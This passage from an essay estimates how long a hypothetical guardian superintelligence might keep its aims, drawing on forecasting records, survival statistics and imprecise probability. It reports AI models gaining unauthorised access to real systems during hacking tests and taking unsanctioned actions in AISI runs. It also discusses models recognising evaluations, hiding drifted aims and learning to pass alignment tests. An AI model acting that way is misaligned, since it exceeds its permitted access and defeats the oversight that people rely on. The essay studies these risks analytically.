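| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they were not simply biased towards predicting slow technological progress. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two trivial rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gives some support for combining several estimates of a guardian's failure rate.

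Forecasters have sometimes done better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. On a test of computer hacking, however, forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. It asked them to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Both groups' median answers were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a model had reached three hours and six minutes.

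In mathematics, AI could make a reference class out of date. The interviewer in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* mentions that mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. The record of mathematicians working without AI may be a poor guide to what they can do with it, and the record of human institutions could be as poor a guide to how long a guardian would last. But these forecasts are about what AI can do, and a more capable system does not necessarily keep its aims for longer.

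All of this evidence covers short periods. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million prediction-market contracts, lasting from hours to years, and found their probabilities well calibrated: events priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Kahneman and Tversky offer a reason to expect forecasts about a guardian to be less well calibrated. Weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature contained the true value about as often as they should, because the forecasters saw similar conditions repeatedly and soon learned the outcome. In studies without such feedback, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer, and were wrong more than 25% of the time.

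A good short-term forecasting record also doesn't show whom to trust about the long term. In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on existential risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The problem is worse for a guardian, because predicting no change would be accurate for so long. At a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, someone who predicted each January that the guardian would survive the year would probably be right for thousands of years in a row. They would look just as reliable as someone making the same prediction about a guardian a thousand times as durable.

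## Whether any observation constrains the estimate

To tell a fragile guardian from a durable one, forecasters need an anchor, which is an observation that rules out some of the possible hazard rates because it would have been very unlikely under those rates. A guardian's resemblance to bacteria suggests a low rate but does not rule out a high one.

### Years without a failure

The most direct candidate is the guardian's own record. If its hazard rate is λ, the chance of n years without a failure is exp(−λn). A common standard is to reject every rate that gave the observed record less than a 5% chance. The boundary is where

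exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, ten years without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3 per year on the hazard rate, which corresponds to a half-life of 2.3 years. That bound is too weak to rule out even the hazard rate of listed companies. The table shows how long a guardian would have to run without a failure to rule out the lowest rate found for each class.

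| Class | Lowest recorded rate per year | Failure-free years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, all endings | 6 in 100 | 50 |
| Constitutions | 2 in 100 | 150 |
| States and empires | 3 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reactors, observed accidents | 4 in 10,000 | 7,500 |
| Mammal species | 0.023 in 1 million | 130 million |

If the annual risk of failure is constant, showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million takes three million years of observation without a failure. Showing that a guardian has at least an even chance of lasting a million years takes about 4.3 million years, and by then the guardian would already have lasted that long.

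Engineers get around this problem by testing many units at once. A thousand guardians running for ten years would supply 10,000 guardian-years, and if they failed independently, a record of no failures would bound the failure rate at 3 in 10,000 per year. But copies of one system share its flaws, so that bound covers only faults that strike one copy at a time. For a flaw that would make every copy fail together, the test is a single ten-year trial, and the bound is still 0.3 per year. A million identical copies running without failure for three years would supply three million guardian-years, but would bound the rate of failure from shared flaws only at 1 per year.

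A short test of many copies also misses failures that come with age, just as a three-year study of thirty-year-olds would miss deaths from old age. If a guardian's aims drift slowly as it learns, a million copies could all look sound in their third year. Builders could try running copies through simulated centuries, but the results would be informative only if the copies behaved in the simulation as they would outside it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic lists as a limitation of its safety case that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

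The rule of three assumes that people would notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the record bounds λ × d, so the bound on λ rises to 3/(d × n). People would probably notice quickly if a guardian stopped working, but one that had begun to pursue something else might hide the change.

Forecasters would learn much more from a failure. If a prototype failed within ten years, the same 5% standard would rule out every hazard rate below about 0.005 per year, because at those rates such an early failure is less than 5% likely. At the rate needed for an even chance of lasting a million years, its probability is about 7 in a million. A short trial can therefore rule out a design, but it can't confirm that the design is durable enough.

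### Natural disasters

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival so far to bound the rate of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and if the natural extinction rate is μ per year, the probability of surviving that long is exp(−200,000μ). That probability is 10% at a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year and one in a million at 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider the first rate a likely upper bound and the second an almost certain one. Counting from two million years ago, when the genus *Homo* appeared, lowers the likely bound to 1 in 870,000 per year.

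Only a surviving species can make this calculation, so its record might be misleadingly long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If that ability arrives by a single chance step, the bias is small. In one of their cases, the step takes a million years on average but extinction usually comes within a thousand. The few species that become observers do so early and see a record of about a thousand years, so a record of 200,000 years would still be strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. The bounds changed by less than a factor of two across all the average waiting times they tried.

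Observer selection bias becomes severe only if observers need a nearly fixed time to appear, such as 195,000 years, because every species with observers would then have already survived that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible, partly because some African communities showed modern behaviour more than 100,000 years before it became widespread.

The bound also agrees with independent evidence. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Large volcanic eruptions happen once every 17,000 years by one estimate, which would be too often for the bound if each one killed everybody. But people in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

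The bound on natural extinction risk from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues constrains the part of the estimate that concerns a guardian's surroundings. It limits how often nature produces something that would wipe out people who had no guardian. In a model with competing risks, it caps one of the hazard rates in the sum and leaves the guardian's own failures uncapped. They restrict the bound to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, which excludes engineered diseases and anything else that people have only recently learned to make.

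It also does not cover every natural threat to the guardian. A solar storm strong enough to wreck power grids would not have harmed people 100,000 years ago, so their survival is no evidence that such storms are rare.

### Present AI systems

Today's AI systems are the closest thing to a guardian that anyone can observe, and people already treat their records as evidence of safety. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That may be reasonable when judging one model over the following months, but it is a very weak bound on a hazard rate, because a month without a failure is compatible with a rate of 36 failures a year.

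A later review shows why even a much longer record might not carry over to a guardian. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. A guardian superintelligence would not have those limits. The reviewers gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the report itself.

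The yearly chance that an AI causes a catastrophe is the chance that it attempts one multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose each is 1 in 1,000. The yearly chance is then one in a million, and the system looks very safe. A guardian equally likely to attempt a catastrophe would succeed nearly every time, because it would have the power to stop anyone on Earth, so its yearly chance would be close to 1 in 1,000. A good record that depends on a system being weak is therefore not evidence that the system would be safe once it is strong.

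The present record also includes failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case in August, seven months after it happened. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

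Even once the incidents are counted, the failure rate depends on what one divides by. Four in 481 million transcripts is about 8 in a billion. But such an incident can't happen without internet access, and only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed any sign of it, which raises the rate to about 4 in 10 million. Three in the original 141,000 is about 2 in 100,000. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The incidents are not all of one kind, but the estimate clearly still depends on the choice of reference class, even with data from a single company's models within a single year.

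These incidents rule out the idea that current training reliably keeps a capable system within its limits, but they don't show that a guardian would fail. They happened in hacking tests with the usual safeguards switched off, whereas a guardian starts out aligned by definition. They also happened within single runs, so they are poor evidence about whether a system's aims would hold for decades.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of such incidents. An estimate that changes within six months is a weak basis for one that has to hold for centuries. The systems are changing quickly too. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again considered the risk from the July models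 low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic argues, partly from its experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones, but acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The argument is strongest for the next model in the series. If each generation had a 95% chance of resembling the previous one in this respect, the chance that the resemblance lasted twenty generations would be 36%.

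People who think well of today's models don't necessarily expect the same of future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology, which isn't what people are worried about. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds it hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Developers do report scores on alignment tests, but training may have just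 taught the models to do well on the tests.

### Whether to give a number at all

So no available observation bounds a guardian's own failure rate. People disagree about what a forecaster should do in that position.

One answer is that the spread of the reference classes is informative, as Freitas-Groff argued about extinction caused by AI. For a guardian, the spread constrains the estimate over very short and very long periods. At every recorded rate, the chance of surviving the first year is at least 90%. Even the lowest mammal rate gives only about a 1 in 10 billion chance of lasting a billion years, so anyone who expects a guardian to last that long needs an argument from its design. Between a decade and a few million years, the classes allow almost any estimate. The argument also works only if a guardian falls within their range, which no observation has shown.

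Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, are more sceptical. Their argument is about extinction caused by AI, but it applies to a guardian almost unchanged. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a personal track record. Past cases work well for coin tosses and fairly well for car insurance, where using a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but they work badly for an event unlike any other. For asteroids, a theory can make up for the lack of past cases, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but no comparable theory exists for the control of a superintelligence.

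A forecaster's track record does little to constrain the estimate, because it barely reflects errors about very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing with 95% confidence which forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster with an excellent record on other questions could therefore put a guardian's yearly risk at 1% or more when it was really one in a million.

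Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify the probabilities it relies on, which it can't do if they are only guesses. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary. The reader added that a sound policy should also do some good if the risk is high.

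The reply seems right. A government that gives up its other defences because it has a guardian is assuming a low failure rate, whether or not it writes one down. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds, but only against basing such a decision on a single figure.

### Using a range of probabilities

Imprecise probability replaces a single probability with a set of them. A forecaster might say that a guardian's chance of lasting a thousand years could be anything from 2% to 95% given the evidence, rather than putting it at 20%.

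Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends a related method that separates randomness from ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, then at least one side in six has a star. Lohn calls this proportion the Belief in a star. Because two sides are blank, at most four in six can have a star, and this proportion is the Plausibility. A forecaster who goes only by the visible sides would put the probability at one in three.

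Suppose the evidence that a guardian would last a thousand years has a weight of 0.02, the evidence against has 0.08, and the remaining 0.9 is ignorance. The Belief is then 2% and the Plausibility 92%. Lohn's formula for turning this back into a probability divides the evidence in favour by all the evidence, which gives 0.02/0.10, or 20%. Somebody with no ignorance, and weights of 0.2 for and 0.8 against, would also get 20%, so the single figure doesn't show how much ignorance lies behind it.

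Combining several opinions brings back an old difficulty, because the result depends on the assumptions used. Lohn considers two experts, one who assigns 15% to a catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, and another who assigns 20% and 80%. One standard rule gives a combined Belief and Plausibility of 4.2% each. Another, which treats disagreement as ignorance, gives 3% and 32%. If the experts are instead ignorant about the remaining 85% and 80%, both rules give 32% and 100%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation in results is an important shortcoming.

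Using a range of probabilities can also make it impossible to learn from observations. Suppose a guardian has the hazard rate of either a state (0.003 per year) or a species (one in a million per year), and a forecaster puts the probability of "species" anywhere from 1% to 99%. A thousand years without a failure multiply the odds on "species" by about 20, so the range becomes 17% to 99.95%. But a forecaster who starts with every value between 0 and 1 still has every value between 0 and 1 afterwards, because every final probability can be reached from some starting probability. To learn anything, the forecaster has to exclude extreme values at the outset, which takes the kind of judgement that the range was meant to avoid.

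A wide range of estimates also causes trouble when people have to act. Consider a contract that pays a city $15 million if the guardian fails within a century and costs it $10 million otherwise, and a second contract with the terms reversed. If the city puts the chance of failure between 10% and 80% and judges each contract by its lowest average payoff in that range, it refuses both, because the first loses $7.5 million on average at 10% and the second loses $5 million on average at 80%. Signing both would earn it $5 million for certain. The city could avoid this mistake by judging the contracts together, but real decisions rarely come in such pairs. A more permissive rule, which allows any choice that is best at some probability in the range, would rule out very little when the range is this wide.

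### Decisions that hold across the range

Some choices don't require a precise rate. The most important is probably keeping the means to replace a guardian, such as a second design, the hardware to run it and people who know how to start it. Let q be the chance that the replacement comes too late or doesn't work. Protection then ends for good at a rate of λq instead of λ. If q is 10%, the rate falls tenfold, whether λ is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion.

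The drawback is that anyone who can replace a guardian can also disable one that works. If a is the yearly chance of a disaster of this kind, the total rate is λq + a. The table uses invented values of 10% for q and 1 in 100,000 for a.

| True hazard rate per year | 1,000 years, no replacement | 1,000 years, with replacement | 1 million years, no replacement | 1 million years, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
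| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 90% | practically nil | practically nil |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 98% | practically nil | practically nil |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99.0% | 37% | practically nil |

Over a thousand years, the replacement system adds 53 percentage points if the guardian is fragile and subtracts less than one if it is durable, so the decision to have it comes close to holding across the whole range. Over a million years it can be a serious mistake, because the danger of misuse comes to exceed the danger it was meant to cover. People could dismantle it once they had good evidence that the guardian was durable, but with these figures they would need about 270,000 years without a failure to rule out the hazard rates at which the system is worth keeping.

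Keeping ordinary defences, such as vaccine stocks, food reserves and shelters, also helps at any failure rate. Suppose they cost 0.1% of the world's income each year. If the guardian is as likely to fail in a given year as a state, people pay about a third of one year's income per failure. If its chance of failing is one in a million per year, they pay a thousand years' income per failure. Even that might be worth paying to avoid extinction, but people would be tempted to stop over such a long time.

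Independent monitoring is also useful across the range, since a replacement helps only if someone notices that it is needed. But monitoring costs money and gives attackers another way in, and the monitors would have to understand a system far more capable than they are. Giving the guardian a fixed term, after which people must renew it, would limit the damage from slow drift. But each renewal is a succession, which may be among the most dangerous moments for a guardian.

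Testing prototypes before relying on one is worthwhile because an early failure would rule out so much. The main drawback is delay. If humanity faces an existential risk of 1 in 1,000 per year without a guardian, ten years of testing carry about a 1% chance of catastrophe.

Whether to build a guardian at all does depend on the rate. Suppose the unguarded risk is again 1 in 1,000 per year, and a guardian would remove it but would be fatal if it failed. Building the guardian would triple the danger if it failed as often as states do, but would cut the danger to a thousandth if its failure rate were one in a million per year.
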